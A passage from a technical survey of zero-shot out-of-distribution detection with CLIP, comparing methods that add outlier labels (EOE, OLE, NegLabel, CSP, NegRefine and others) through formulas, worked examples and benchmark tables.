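Summarising first makes the far prompt practical for long lists, because a single request can cover all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K.

Each prompt also contains a sample question with its answer. In the far prompt, the sample classes are a husky, a Garfield cat, churches and a truck, and the answer is black stone, mountain, ginkgo tree, river and rapeseed. The near prompt shows trumpets, helmets and rucksacks as look-alikes of a water jug.

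For one near test, with ImageNet-20 as ID, Cao and colleagues removed every candidate whose cosine similarity to a known name exceeded 0.85. If they had deleted only identical names, too many ID images would have matched the outlier labels.

### The score and the submarine

EOE takes the largest probability among the known names and subtracts a fraction β of the largest probability among the outlier labels:

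$$S_{\text{EOE}}(x) = \max_{i \le K} \, p_i(x) \;-\; \beta \, \max_{k > K} \, p_k(x)$$

Here the softmax runs over all K + L names, with the known names numbered first. Its temperature is 1, as in MCM, so all the probabilities are close to 1/(K + L). The main experiments use β = 0.25.

The invented similarities from the ten-class list show what the subtraction does. Suppose the language model proposes 30 outlier labels, three for each class, including "submarine". The locomotive has a similarity of 0.18 to "garbage truck", 0.22 to "submarine" and 0.10 to every other label. Each of the two trucks has the same similarity to every outlier label as to the other nine known names.

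| Image | Largest known-class probability | Largest outlier-label probability | EOE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage truck, clear view | 0.0304 | 0.0249 | 0.0242 |
| Garbage truck in fog | 0.0265 | 0.0250 | 0.0203 |
| Steam locomotive, if "submarine" also had a similarity of 0.10 | 0.0270 | 0.0249 | 0.0208 |
| Steam locomotive, with "submarine" at 0.22 | 0.0269 | 0.0280 | 0.0199 |

MCM ranked the locomotive above the truck in fog. Adding "submarine" to the list moves the locomotive below the truck in fog, and a threshold between 0.0199 and 0.0203 then accepts both trucks and rejects the locomotive. Most of the change comes from the subtracted term. Without it (β = 0), the locomotive would still score higher than the truck in fog, at 0.0269 compared with 0.0265. Cao and colleagues likewise use the subtraction because outlier labels that appear only in the denominator hardly affect the distribution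 of scores. On ImageNet-1K, removing the subtraction raises average FPR95 from 30.09% to 37.54%.

In the paper's experiment with ImageNet-10 as ID, GPT-3.5 proposed "submarine" as a look-alike, and it matched pictures of steam locomotives better than any other label on the list, presumably because both are long, dark and made of metal. With the ID and OOD datasets swapped, images of antelopes matched the outlier label "giraffe". An outlier label can therefore help without being correct, as long as it fits the outlier better than the ID class names do.

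Cao and colleagues illustrate this with two-dimensional plots of the softmax outputs, in which outliers of one class cluster around a shared wrong name. The plots don't show how much of the overall improvement comes from such names. Some of the proposed names were right. For example, the language model proposed "zebra" for "horse", and zebra is one of the 20 outlier classes in the same test.

### Results in 2024

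Cao and colleagues compared EOE with MCM, MaxLogit and CLIPN, a version of CLIP with a second text encoder for negative descriptions. CLIPN's developers trained that encoder on a large additional dataset, whereas the other three detectors use CLIP unchanged.

| Test | MCM, FPR95 | MaxLogit, FPR95 | CLIPN, FPR95 | EOE, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far: birds, cars, food or pets as ID | 2.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
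| Far: ImageNet-1K as ID | 42.77 | 69.08 | 30.39 | 30.09 |
| Near: ImageNet-10 against ImageNet-20, both directions | 11.20 | 11.85 | 10.74 | 9.07 |
| Fine-grained: half of each bird, car, food or pet dataset against the other half | 68.72 | 64.11 | 56.05 | 60.52 |

EOE's largest absolute gain over MCM is nearly 13 points, on ImageNet-1K, where it matches CLIPN without the extra training that CLIPN needs. Its average is also close to the 30.5% that De la Jara and colleagues reached without outlier names, although the two averages come from different experiments.

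CLIPN leads on the fine-grained tests. EOE improves on MCM on all four datasets, most on pets, where FPR95 falls from 63.92% to 52.55%. On cars, however, EOE has an FPR95 of 76.83%, compared with 72.18% for MaxLogit, so adding 500 car names helps less than switching to a simpler score.

The main test of near outliers is also fairly easy, with only ten or twenty known classes. Cao and colleagues ran two harder tests with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID. FPR95 fell from 79.40% to 73.63% on NINCO and from 88.71% to 85.99% on SSB-hard, another collection of near outliers, so the detector still accepts most of the outliers in both tests.

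Requesting more names made little difference. On ImageNet-1K, average FPR95 was 33.36% with 100 names, 32.94% with 300 and 30.09% with 500. For near outliers, it rose slightly, from 8.40% with one name per class to 9.92% with ten.

The improvement on ImageNet-1K also holds for other vision-language models. Average FPR95 fell from 60.38% to 37.16% with GroupViT and from 58.63% to 36.97% with ALIGN. When sketches of the ImageNet classes replaced the photographs as ID images, average FPR95 fell from 70.13% to 42.94%. However, these runs all use the same four outlier sets, and the gains differ sharply from one set to another.

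| Outlier set (ImageNet-1K as ID) | MCM, FPR95 | EOE, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 30.92 | 12.29 |
| SUN scenes | 37.59 | 20.40 |
| Places scenes | 44.71 | 30.16 |
| Textures | 57.85 | 57.53 |

The generated names may explain the higher FPR95 on the texture set. Cao and colleagues list 300 names, and nearly all describe landscapes, weather or plants, such as "Sunflower", "Waterfall" and "Snowy alpine landscape". These names fit pictures of plants and scenery but not close-ups of surfaces and patterns. CLIP itself is not the cause, because FPR95 on that set falls to 24.29% with the true texture names.

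The worked example in the prompt may also partly explain the scenery in the list, since its answer consists of a stone, a mountain, a river and two plants. If so, the example happens to suit the benchmark, where three of the four outlier sets contain plants or scenes. The same list might help much less with other kinds of outliers, such as tools or machines. It is also less varied than its length suggests, because a run of nearly fifty names occurs more than once.

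### Outlier labels that fit known classes

Some of the proposed names overlap with the known classes. The outlier list for ImageNet-1K includes "Hot air balloon", "Vibrant coral reef" and "Majestic volcano eruption", but ImageNet-1K already has classes called balloon, coral reef and volcano. Comparing strings finds only identical names, so all three stay on the list.

One alternative score that Cao and colleagues tried shows how common such matches can be. The score is 1/K, its lowest possible value, when an image's best match is an outlier label, and the MCM score otherwise. Its FPR95 was 100% on two tests: NINCO with ImageNet-1K as ID, and one half of the food classes against the other.

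That can happen only if more than about 5% of the ID images match an outlier label best. Those images all score 1/K, so the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images drops to 1/K, and every outlier is accepted too. On the same two tests, EOE's own score had an FPR95 of 73.63% and 37.95%. It subtracts only a quarter of the outlier label's probability, so an ID image that strongly matches its own class can still be accepted when an outlier label overlaps with that class.

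### Comparing prompts and language models

Cao and colleagues tested whether the outlier labels have to name categories that look like the known ones by changing only that part of the prompt. In the "dissimilar" version, they asked for categories that look different from the known ones, and in the "irrelevant" version, they dropped the condition on appearance. They then kept the original request for look-alikes and replaced GPT-3.5 with other language models.

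| Names used | ImageNet-1K / Textures, FPR95 | ImageNet-1K / NINCO, FPR95 | Half of the food classes / other half, FPR95 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 57.85 | 79.40 | 43.38 | 60.21 |
| GPT-3.5, irrelevant | 60.69 | 79.36 | 41.89 | 60.64 |
| GPT-3.5, dissimilar | 58.86 | 75.10 | 40.00 | 57.98 |
| GPT-3.5, look-alikes | 57.55 | 73.63 | 37.95 | 56.37 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, look-alikes | 54.40 | 73.80 | 37.08 | 55.09 |
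| Mixtral-8x7B, look-alikes | 56.95 | 73.70 | 33.48 | 54.71 |
| Gemini Pro, look-alikes | 56.56 | 72.88 | 33.73 | 54.39 |
| GPT-4, look-alikes | 53.65 | 73.41 | 35.66 | 54.24 |

Names of things that look like the known classes work best on all three tests, and irrelevant names work no better than using no names. But names of things that are supposed to look different from the known classes still achieve more than half of the average improvement, which is hard to explain if the names work because of visual resemblance.

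The prompts may be part of the explanation. In the published near-outlier examples, all three versions of the prompt give trumpets, helmets and rucksacks as the sample answer for a water jug. For "horse", the dissimilar version returned pineapple, laptop and mountain, and the irrelevant version returned pineapple, laptop and sunglasses. If the other names were as similar, the 2.7-point difference between these two versions could be due to chance in which names the model returned. Look-alike names outperformed dissimilar ones by only 1.6 points.

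The choice of language model matters even less. The five averages are within about two points of each other, and Mixtral, an open-weights model, is within half a point of GPT-4. Using the true outlier names makes a much larger difference. On the food classes, they give an FPR95 of 11.34%, compared with 33.48% for the best language model. A more capable language model can supply more plausible names, but it still has no information about which outliers will arrive.

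Claude 2 declined to process a class list as long as ImageNet-1K's, and LLaMA2-7B did not follow the required output format. Both models did produce outlier labels for the ten classes of ImageNet-10, and EOE had a lower FPR95 with these labels than with those from GPT-3.5.

### Classes that the language model does not know

EOE assumes that the language model recognises the known classes. It may not recognise a factory's internal part numbers or a newly described species, and its proposed look-alikes would then be arbitrary. Cao and colleagues suggest first asking the language model whether it understands the class names. If it doesn't, the detector uses MCM instead. Alternatively, the user can describe what each class looks like in the prompt and request look-alikes based on that description.

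They did not test either remedy. The first requires the language model to reliably flag class names it can't interpret, but it may misread a name without flagging it. Falling back on MCM also provides little protection if the class is unfamiliar to CLIP too, because MCM needs ID images to match their class names clearly. Describing the class in the prompt can improve the outlier labels, but it doesn't change how CLIP embeds an unfamiliar class name.

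### Condensing a long list of names

Incorrect outlier names can also help when they don't come from a language model. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure* (Ding and Pang, 2024) starts from a public list of 11,508 nouns and removes every label that overlaps with a known class or with a class in the test outliers. None of its results therefore depend on naming the outliers exactly, which makes them better evidence than EOE's results that incorrect names can work.

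Their method, OLE, builds on CLIPN. For each known class j, CLIPN computes p<sub>j</sub><sup>yes</sup>, the softmax probability of the class, and p<sub>j</sub><sup>no</sup>, the second encoder's probability that the image does not belong to it. The outlier score, which is high for outliers, is

$$g(x) = 1 - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \left(1 - p_j^{\text{no}}(x)\right) p_j^{\text{yes}}(x)$$

OLE adds outlier embeddings to the denominator of p<sub>j</sub><sup>yes</sup>. An image that resembles them gets lower class probabilities and thus a higher outlier score.

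Adding all the nouns makes detection worse, for two reasons. They greatly outnumber the known classes and take probability away from them, and many mean nearly the same as a known class. Ding and Pang therefore replace the nouns with 200 embeddings in three steps:

1. They fit a mixture of 500 normal distributions to the noun embeddings and keep only the 500 centres.
2. They measure each centre's similarity to the closest known name and keep the 50 centres with the lowest values.
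3. They add 150 embeddings between these centres and the known classes. To do so, they sort the known names into five clusters, take the 30 most remote names in each, and mix each name e with its nearest outlier centre o.

The mixture is (1 − α)o + αe, with α drawn at random between 0 and 0.5, so the outlier centre o always has at least half the weight. On ImageNet-1K with the usual four outlier sets, only the combination of clustering and filtering beats plain CLIPN.

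| Outlier embeddings added to CLIPN | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.10 | 93.10 |
| All nouns | 35.60 | 91.82 |
| 500 cluster centres | 31.45 | 92.71 |
| Nouns far from the known classes, without clustering | 32.73 | 92.32 |
| 50 cluster centres far from the known classes | 26.51 | 94.23 |
| The same 50 centres and 150 mixtures | 24.12 | 94.51 |

OLE's final FPR95 is six points lower than EOE's, but OLE starts from CLIPN's 31.10% and EOE from MCM's 42.77%. The proposed names lower FPR95 by 7 points for OLE and by nearly 13 for EOE.

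The source of the names affects results on individual outlier sets more than the average result. Ding and Pang also tried the class names of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1K comes. Average FPR95 was 25.09%, close to the result with the nouns. On the iNaturalist plants it was 0.89%, compared with 7.61% for the nouns. ImageNet-21K has many plant classes, and close relatives of the test plants probably remained after exact overlaps were removed.

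OLE helps less when the outliers are close to the known classes. On ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because an ImageNet classifier confidently misclassified them, OLE lowers CLIPN's FPR95 only from 54.30% to 52.55%. MaxLogit reaches 52.35% without any outlier names.

### Names from newer models

EOE prompts a language model for names of classes that resemble the known ones, whereas OLE first discards the names closest to the known classes. The two are compatible because EOE's prompts are about appearance, while OLE's filter compares the embeddings of names. For example, a submarine may look like one of the known vehicles even if its name is far in meaning from "garbage truck".

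*NegAS* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) applies both criteria to object detectors, which locate and label several objects in one image. GPT-4o proposes candidate labels. The first filter averages CLIP's image embeddings for each known class and keeps candidates whose names match one of these averages. The second ranks the remaining candidates by their text similarity to the closest known class name and keeps the least similar. In the paper's example, this filter discards "school bus" and "sofa" as too close to known classes. The paper reports that Qwen3, an open model, works about as well as GPT-4o. NegAS lowers FPR95 by 11.4% on COCO and 25.5% on OpenImages, but it also trains new prompt embeddings and changes the score, so these gains can't be attributed to the names alone.

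Other methods give the language model images as well as text. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses LLaVA, a model that accepts both. For near outliers, it shows LLaVA one typical photograph of each known class and asks for names of things that look similar. This approach failed for far outliers because the names stayed too close to the photographs, so the far procedure uses no ID images. Instead, GPT-4 groups the known classes into broad categories, LLaVA proposes outlier names, and an image generator draws the name least similar to its category. LLaVA then receives the drawing and proposes the final label.

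They tested the far procedure with EOE's score on birds, cars, food and pets, and reran EOE with names from LLaVA. With 12 names per known class, average FPR95 was 1.43% for the far procedure and 1.65% for EOE. The whole difference comes from the food dataset, where the drawings cut FPR95 from 2.22% to 1.12%. The far procedure was slightly worse than EOE on birds and pets. MaxLogit averaged 1.59%, which is also lower than the rerun EOE. EOE had clearly beaten MaxLogit on these datasets in the 2024 experiments, so its advantage there depends on the language model or on details of the setup.

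Look-alike names can also do harm when they imitate known classes that don't resemble the actual outliers, because these names are far from the outliers and can still match ID images. *ANTS* (2025) therefore generates look-alike names only for the known classes that most resemble suspected outliers.

Evaluations of EOE don't always use newer language models. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) reran EOE with GPT-3.5, using the far prompt for common outliers and the near prompt for hard ones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) also uses the original prompts, but changes the near prompt to request 500 names for all 1,000 classes together instead of three for each class.

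The same benchmark uses GPT-5.4 to generate a much longer list of about 19,600 labels for the 1,000 classes. It removes every label that matches a class name or one of its synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database that groups words by meaning. This filter catches overlaps that EOE would miss, because EOE only checks for identical strings. The remaining labels go into NegLabel, which normally takes its outlier labels from WordNet.

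## Outlier labels drawn from a dictionary

NegLabel replaces the language model with a dictionary. Jiang and colleagues start from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, tens of thousands of words, and use the known class names to choose among them. They leave out other parts of speech because most of those words either have a related noun or adjective or don't name anything specific. The user supplies only the known class names, whereas EOE also requires the user to say whether to expect far, near or fine-grained outliers.

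### Selecting words far from the known classes

An outlier label helps if it matches outliers more often than it matches ID images. With no images of either kind, Jiang and colleagues work from text embeddings and assume that a word far from the known names will rarely match an ID image. The selection has four steps:

1. CLIP's text encoder embeds every known name and every dictionary word in the sentence "The nice [word]."
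2. For each word w, NegLabel computes the cosine similarity to all K known names and reverses the sign, so that larger values mean greater distance.
3. The 5th percentile of these K values is the word's distance from the known classes:

$$d(w) = \text{percentile}_{5}\,\{-\cos(e_w, e_k) : k = 1, \dots, K\}$$

4. The 10,000 words with the largest distances become the outlier labels.

This takes a few minutes on one graphics card and happens once per list of classes. Comparing an image with all 10,000 labels then adds about a millisecond.

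With 1,000 known classes, the 5th percentile is roughly the distance to the 50th-closest class name. The minimum depends only on the closest name, so it would exclude a word near a class name whose embedding is far from the rest, as some are, even if the word were far from the other 999. On ImageNet-1K, average FPR95 is 25.40% with the 5th percentile and 26.81% with the minimum. The exact percentile hardly matters between the 1st and the 50th, where every setting that Jiang and colleagues tried gives between 25.40% and 26.03%. With only ten known classes, the 5th percentile is close to the minimum.

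A drawback of the percentile is that a word meaning nearly the same as one known class still counts as distant if the 50th-closest class name is far away.

The sentence around the word affects the results more than the percentile does. With "A photo of a [word]", average FPR95 is 36.78%, over 11 points worse than with "The nice [word]." Most of the difference comes from Textures. Jiang and colleagues compared eight templates on the same four outlier sets they used for their main result, so some of the advantage of "The nice [word]." may not carry over to other outliers.

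### The score and the groups

NegLabel uses the score that Fort and colleagues applied to the true outlier names, the known names' share of the softmax. Under the proportionality condition described earlier, this share ranks images by their likelihood ratio. NegLabel also splits the outlier labels into G = 100 groups of 100, computes the share separately for each group, and averages the results:

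$$S(x) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i(x)/\tau} + \sum_{j \in \text{group } g} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ is 0.01, whereas MCM and EOE use 1. A long list needs the lower value. At τ = 0.01, one label with a similarity of 0.30 has as much weight as about 22,000 labels with a similarity of 0.20. At τ = 1, it has only 1.1 times the weight of a single label with a similarity of 0.20, so thousands of poor matches outweigh even an excellent one. When Jiang and colleagues ran the ungrouped score with the true outlier names, average FPR95 was 64.20% at τ = 1 and 14.69% at τ = 0.01.

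The numerator sums the probabilities of all the known names instead of taking only the highest, so confusion between known classes does little harm. Jiang and colleagues show an ID photograph of a husky in a shark costume. CLIP classifies it as a great white shark and also assigns some probability to two breeds of sled dog, but all three names are on the known list, so their probabilities add up. The sum's overall advantage is uncertain, because without groups it raises AUROC from 93.46% to 93.76% but also raises FPR95 from 27.48% to 28.19%.

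Grouping limits how much a single overlapping label can lower an ID image's score. Suppose the known names have a total weight of 1 for some ID image, one overlapping label has a weight of 3, and the other outlier labels have almost none. In a single pool, the score is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. With 100 groups, the group containing the overlapping label scores 25%, the other 99 score close to 100%, and the average is about 99%. An outlier that matches 50 labels with a weight of 3, each in a different group, still scores only 62.5%.

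The same arithmetic causes grouping to miss an outlier that matches only one label, even if that label is its correct name. Grouping therefore works better with long lists in which many labels fit each outlier at least loosely. Grouping lowers FPR95 from 28.19% to 25.40% with the selected words but only from 34.82% to 34.69% with random ones. Results change little between 50 and 1,000 groups.

### Results on ImageNet-1K

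NegLabel's average AUROC is 94.21%, and its average FPR95 of 25.40% is nearly five points below EOE's. The table gives FPR95 for each outlier set. The MCM figures come from Jiang and colleagues' own run, and the last column uses the true names.

| Outlier set | MCM | EOE | NegLabel | True names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 32.20 | 12.29 | 1.91 | 1.47 |
| SUN scenes | 38.80 | 20.40 | 20.53 | 7.11 |
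| Places scenes | 46.20 | 30.16 | 35.59 | 25.32 |
| Textures | 58.50 | 57.53 | 43.56 | 24.88 |
| Average | 43.93 | 30.09 | 25.40 | 14.69 |

Dictionary labels do almost as well as the true names on the plants, but on the two scene collections they have no advantage over EOE's 500 generated names, many of which describe landscapes. Jiang and colleagues attribute the plant result to ImageNet-1K's many animals and foods, which leave plant names far from most of its classes.

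WordNet's large botanical vocabulary is probably just as important. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* reports NegLabel's results with a list of common English words in place of WordNet. FPR95 on the plants rises from 1.91% to 65.43%, while on SUN it rises by less than four points and on Places it falls slightly. Jiang and colleagues themselves tried the titles of English Wikipedia articles and got an average FPR95 of 47.78%, which is worse than MCM gets without outlier labels.

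A dictionary may well contain the exact names of the test outliers. Jiang and colleagues consider this fair if the dictionary is large enough, and compare it to testing CLIP on categories it may have seen in training. This is reasonable for plants and landscapes, which a general dictionary covers, but such a test is less informative about outliers without a common name, such as defective factory parts.

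NegLabel still works well when the ID images change in style. With sketches of the ImageNet classes as ID images, its average FPR95 rises only to 27.42%, compared with 42.94% for EOE. CLIP often splits its probability for a sketch among several known classes, but this matters less when the score adds up the probabilities of all the known names.

### Selected words and random words

Jiang and colleagues varied the number of labels and compared the selected words with words drawn at random from WordNet. All values are average FPR95 on the same benchmark.

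| Number of labels | Words farthest from the known classes | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.24 | 45.00 |
| 200 | 46.20 | 40.97 |
| 1,000 | 36.14 | 35.69 |
| 2,000 | 30.42 | 34.99 |
| 5,000 | 26.63 | 34.67 |
| 10,000 | 25.40 | 34.69 |
| 20,000 | 26.56 | 34.23 |
| 50,000 | 31.67 | 34.03 |

The 100 words farthest from the known classes are useless because they are far from the outliers too. The next 100 must include some that fit plants, since adding them lowers FPR95 on iNaturalist from 99.30% to 2.59%. Up to 1,000 labels, random words work at least as well as selected ones. Selected words do better at around 10,000 labels, and beyond that each additional word is closer to the known classes and more likely to match ID images.

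With 10,000 random words as outlier labels, FPR95 is nine points lower than MCM's, and selecting the words lowers it by another nine. NegLabel therefore gets half of its improvement over MCM without a selection rule, from a long word list and a score suited to it.

### The binomial argument for more labels

Jiang and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why more labels should help. In this model, a label matches an image if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Each of M labels matches an ID image with probability p₁ and an outlier with a higher probability p₂, and all matches are independent. The detector counts the matches and flags images with too many.

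The number of matches then follows a binomial distribution, which is close to normal for large M. For ID images, it has a mean of Mp₁ and a standard deviation of √(Mp₁(1 − p₁)). For outliers, p₂ takes the place of p₁. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID images is 1.645 standard deviations above the ID mean, and FPR95 is the probability that an outlier's count stays below it. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, this gives

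$$\text{FPR95} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)} \;-\; \sqrt{M}\,(p_2-p_1)}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}\right)$$

Since p₂ is larger than p₁, the expression in brackets falls as M grows, and FPR95 falls with it. The gap between the two means grows in proportion to M, while the standard deviations grow only in proportion to √M.

For example, suppose p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.20. With 100 labels, ID images have 10 matches on average with a standard deviation of 3, so the threshold is 14.9. Outliers have 20 matches on average with a standard deviation of 4. The threshold is 1.27 standard deviations below their mean, which gives an FPR95 of about 10%. With 400 labels, the means are 40 and 80 and the standard deviations are 6 and 8. The threshold is 49.9, which is 3.77 standard deviations below the outliers' mean, and FPR95 is about 0.008%.

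### What happens when labels are correlated

The matches are not independent in practice. A picture of a yellow flower may match "African daisy", "corn marigold" and dozens of other flower names, while a picture of a bridge matches none of them. Images also differ in how many labels they match. A cluttered street scene may match more labels than a plain product photograph, and adding labels to the list doesn't remove this difference.

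To see the effect, suppose every pair of labels has the same correlation ρ between their matches, both among ID images and among outliers. The variance of the number of matches is then

$$\text{Var}(c) = M\,p(1-p)\left[1 + (M-1)\rho\right]$$

For large M, the standard deviation and the gap between the means both grow in proportion to M. The M labels are equivalent to only M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.01, any number of labels is equivalent to fewer than 100 independent ones. The following values use the same match probabilities as before and assume that the counts remain roughly normal.

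| Number of labels | FPR95 if independent | FPR95 with a correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.3% | 29.5% |
| 400 | 0.008% | 15.8% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 10.5% |
| No limit | 0 | 10.3% |

FPR95 also levels off in the experiment with random words, falling by ten points between 100 and 5,000 words but by less than one point between 5,000 and 50,000. If matches were independent, it should keep falling towards zero, because drawing more words at random doesn't change the average match probabilities.

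Jiang and colleagues also tested the count as a score, using the 10,000 selected words and a similarity threshold of 0.25. It averaged an FPR95 of 60.97% and an AUROC of 78.12%, which they take as support for their analysis. But the model predicts far better results. With 10,000 independent labels, match probabilities of only 1.0% and 1.5% would give an FPR95 of about 0.3%. The count's FPR95 came close to this on the plants, at 3.47%, but was 89.44% on Places.

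They acknowledge that new labels eventually overlap in meaning with earlier ones or match ID images more often, so the improvement can't continue forever. They also extend the proof to labels with different match probabilities, but the extension still sums the labels' variances, which is correct only if the labels are uncorrelated. The argument therefore explains why adding a second label helps, but it doesn't justify a list of 10,000 labels.

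### Distant names and look-alike names

One would expect NegLabel's distant names to suit outliers from another domain and EOE's look-alikes to suit outliers close to a known class.

In *NegRefine*, Ansari, Wang and Xiong (2025) directly tested NegLabel's rule by running NegLabel with different shares of the dictionary, always starting with the farthest words. They used images of plants, the varied photographs of OpenImage-O, and NINCO, whose outliers are harder to tell from ImageNet classes.

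| Share of the dictionary | iNaturalist plants, FPR95 | OpenImage-O, FPR95 | NINCO, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.85 | 28.62 | 68.70 |
| 30% | 3.16 | 27.25 | 67.78 |
| 60% | 5.53 | 27.28 | 67.74 |
| 100% | 8.53 | 28.05 | 68.59 |

Adding words closer to the known classes more than quadruples the error on plants. On the other two sets, it helps slightly at first. The direction is as expected, but on NINCO the improvement is only about one point.

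Look-alike names don't do better on these near outliers either. EOE's FPR95 on NINCO was 73.63%, five points higher than NegLabel's. On ImageNet-10 against ImageNet-20, EOE averaged 9.07% over the two directions, compared with 4.85% for NegLabel. A long dictionary list can therefore beat a short list of look-alikes even when the outliers are near. But the two methods also differ in their scoring functions and list lengths, so these results don't show that distant names are better in themselves.

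When outliers are fine-grained, the useful names are among the dictionary words closest to the ID labels. For a bird classifier, they are the names of species missing from its list, such as "ovenbird". NegLabel's rule discards these words, whereas EOE uses a fine-grained prompt to request them. Jiang and colleagues tested NegLabel with birds, cars, food and pets as ID and had an average FPR95 below 0.5% on each, but the outliers were plants, scenes and textures.

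### Adding adjectives to general nouns

The conjugated semantic pool (CSP), which Chen, Gao and Xu introduced in 2024, extends NegLabel by adding broader labels, because a specific noun fits few outliers. According to Ansari and colleagues, CSP joins adjectives from WordNet to general nouns such as "area", "creature" or "item", picked at random from a list of 14. One resulting label, "pinnate-leaved item", can match many kinds of object with feather-shaped leaves or decorations.

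*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) reports that CSP lowers average FPR95 on the usual four outlier sets from NegLabel's 25.40% to 17.51%. The largest gain is on Textures, where FPR95 falls from 43.56% to 25.52%. Broad descriptions plausibly suit close-ups of surfaces and patterns better than object names do.

Much of this gain disappears on cleaner data. Besides the overlap of almost 60% in Places, Ansari and colleagues report that about a quarter of the images sampled from SUN and from Textures show an ImageNet class. They therefore kept only the iNaturalist plants and replaced the other three sets with OpenImage-O, NINCO, and Clean, a collection of 2,715 hand-checked outliers from twelve older datasets. On these four sets, the average FPR95 is 35.11% for NegLabel and 34.47% for CSP, a difference of 0.6 points.

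### Labels that also fit known classes

The main objection to dictionary lists is that they contain overlapping labels even after the labels are selected by distance. Ansari and colleagues give four examples of ImageNet images that CSP wrongly rejects.

| ID image | Known name and similarity | Best outlier label and similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Daisy | "daisy", 0.319 | "blue-eyed African daisy", 0.348 |
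| Beach | "beach", 0.275 | "Costa Rica", 0.315 |
| Bee on a flower | "bee", 0.302 | "tickseed sunflower", 0.319 |
| Leaf-shaped necklace | "necklace", 0.289 | "pinnate-leaved item", 0.291 |

The first label names a subcategory of a known class. CLIP tends to give specific names a higher similarity than general ones, so the subcategory can have a higher similarity than the known class even if the picture shows an ordinary daisy. A second label on the list, "African daisy", has a similarity of 0.342. If all the labels were in one group, these two alone would reduce the image's score to about 3%.

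Proper nouns cause trouble through association. The photographed beach isn't in Costa Rica, but CLIP's training data probably often paired the country's name with pictures of beaches. Both labels are correct for the bee and the necklace, because one picture shows two things and the other shows one thing that fits two descriptions.

Grouping reduces the effect of one or two such labels but can't help much if dozens of flower names match the same image of a daisy. As with EOE, low scores for ID images also lower the threshold, so more outliers are accepted as ID.

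### Filtering the list and pairing the labels

In NegRefine, Ansari and colleagues start from CSP's labels and use a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to remove the first two kinds of overlap. They ask the model whether each label is a proper noun, and whether it is a subcategory of any of the ten known names with the most similar text embeddings. They remove the label if the model answers "yes" to any of these questions.

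The first question removed 1,749 labels, or 20.6% of the list, including "Budapest" and "Golden Gate Bridge". The second removed 307, or 3.6%, including "tandoor", a kind of stove. Ansari and colleagues expect that removing proper nouns does little harm, because an outlier that matches "Tobago" should also match a general word such as "island". They decided against WordNet's own hierarchy of categories, which places "African daisy" beside "daisy" instead of below it.

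Filtering can't solve the case of the bee, because "tickseed sunflower" is a legitimate outlier label. For such images, NegRefine joins the five best known names and the five best outlier labels into 25 phrases, such as "bee and tickseed sunflower". If the image shows both things, the phrase should fit better than the outlier label alone. For the bee, the similarity rises from 0.319 to 0.344. Let s<sub>ij</sub> be the similarity of the image to the phrase that joins known name i and outlier label j, and s<sub>j</sub> its similarity to the outlier label alone. The additional score is

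$$S_{\text{MM}}(x) = \max_{i,j} \frac{e^{s_{ij}(x)/\tau}}{e^{s_{ij}(x)/\tau} + e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

The final score is NegLabel's score plus twice S<sub>MM</sub>.

The joined phrase can also fit an outlier slightly better than the label alone. For one outlier from NINCO, which the phrase describes incorrectly, the similarity still rose by 0.0158, giving an S<sub>MM</sub> of 0.83, compared with a rise of 0.0624 and an S<sub>MM</sub> of 0.998 for an ID image in the same figure. The additional score therefore differs by about 0.17 between the two images, or 0.34 after doubling.

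| Method | Average FPR95 on the cleaner sets | FPR95 on NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| CSP | 34.47 | 68.65 |
| CSP with filtered labels | 31.88 | 65.93 |
| CSP with the additional score | 31.70 | 63.57 |
| NegRefine (both) | 30.12 | 61.96 |

Each change helps on its own, and combining them helps most. With the additional score in place, removing the 307 subcategories lowers average FPR95 by 0.88 points, and removing the 1,749 proper nouns lowers it by 0.61. Removing a subcategory therefore helps several times as much per label. The choice of language model hardly matters, since four open models give an average FPR95 between 30.04% and 30.26%.

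These gains are much larger than the variation between runs, which is at most about 0.4 points on any of the four sets. But NegRefine still accepts 62% of the NINCO outliers, so overlapping labels explain only a small part of the error on near outliers.

### Subtracting the overlap

Debiased negative mining, from May 2026, corrects the score instead of deciding which labels overlap. It treats the dictionary as a mixture in which a share w of the words overlap with known classes and the rest are true outlier labels. Let E<sub>dict</sub> be the average of e<sup>s/τ</sup> over the dictionary words for a given image, and E<sub>overlap</sub> the average over overlapping labels. The average over true outlier labels is then

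$$E_{\text{out}} = \frac{E_{\text{dict}} - w\,E_{\text{overlap}}}{1 - w}$$

Suppose w is 0.5 and E<sub>dict</sub> is 5 for both an ID image and an outlier. If E<sub>overlap</sub> is 8 for the ID image and 1 for the outlier, the corrected average is 2 for the ID image and 9 for the outlier. Labels that describe the ID image's own class no longer raise its average.

Neither w nor the overlapping labels are known. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* treats w as a tuning value, set to 0.5, and imitates the overlapping labels by adding a little random noise to the embeddings of the known names. It also replaces selection by distance with selection by density, keeping the 12,000 words whose 100 nearest neighbours in the dictionary are closest, on the theory that words in dense regions represent the dictionary best.

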